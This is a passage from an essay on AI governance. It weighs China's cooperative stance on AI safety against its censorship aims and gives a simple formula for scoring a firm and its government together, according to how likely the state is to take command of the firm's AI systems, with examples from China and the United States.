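Abroad, China has been more cooperative. In February 2025 it launched a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. The new body proposed working together to prevent serious risks, although the international network of such institutes had left Chinese bodies out. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a strong appetite for cooperation. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* objects that China's proposals emphasise state sovereignty and make no commitment to free expression or access to information. Both can be right, because a government may sincerely want to prevent accidents and also want rules that don't restrict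 its censorship.

### When to score firm and government separately

Let $q$ be the chance that the state takes command of a firm's AI system once the system matters enough. If $F$ is the observer's score for the firm acting independently and $G$ is her score for its government, the firm's real score is

$$(1-q)F + qG,$$

so its distance from the government's score is $(1-q)(F-G)$.

Suppose she gives an independent Chinese firm 40 and the Chinese government 15. If $q$ is 0.2, the firm scores 35 and is clearly a separate candidate. If $q$ is 0.9, it scores 17.5, and the distinction hardly matters.

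A low $q$ is reasonable for today's products, because founders choose what to build and sell, and whether to publish it, within the content rules. For transformative AI, $q$ should be much higher. The state intervened against Manus, a $2 billion start-up that had already left China, and it would have far more reason to intervene against a laboratory with a decisive strategic advantage.

An important exception could arise if Chinese leaders don't expect AGI, because a laboratory might then build it before they understand what the laboratory has. The firm would be in control for a while, and its caution and aims would matter a great deal. This period deserves more weight if AI is likely to improve very suddenly than if officials are likely to have years of warning.

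By the same test, American firms look closer to their government. The US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market with one letter, and had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. American agencies can also secretly demand data from firms, though courts have some power to review these demands. Anyone who sets $q$ at 0.9 for China because of Manus can't set it near zero for the United States.

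She has grounds for a lower figure. Anthropic could openly defy the Pentagon and challenge it in court, and no Chinese AI firm is known to have done anything similar. But the dispute was over a product the Pentagon could replace, and $q$ would be higher for a system it couldn't replace.

Merging firm and government may also change less in the American case. In the earlier example the Western firm scored 44.8 and the government 47.2, so even a $q$ of 0.5 raises the firm's score by only 1.2 points. The merger matters more to someone who greatly prefers American firms to the American government, because her ranking depends on the firms being able to refuse the government when their systems matter most.
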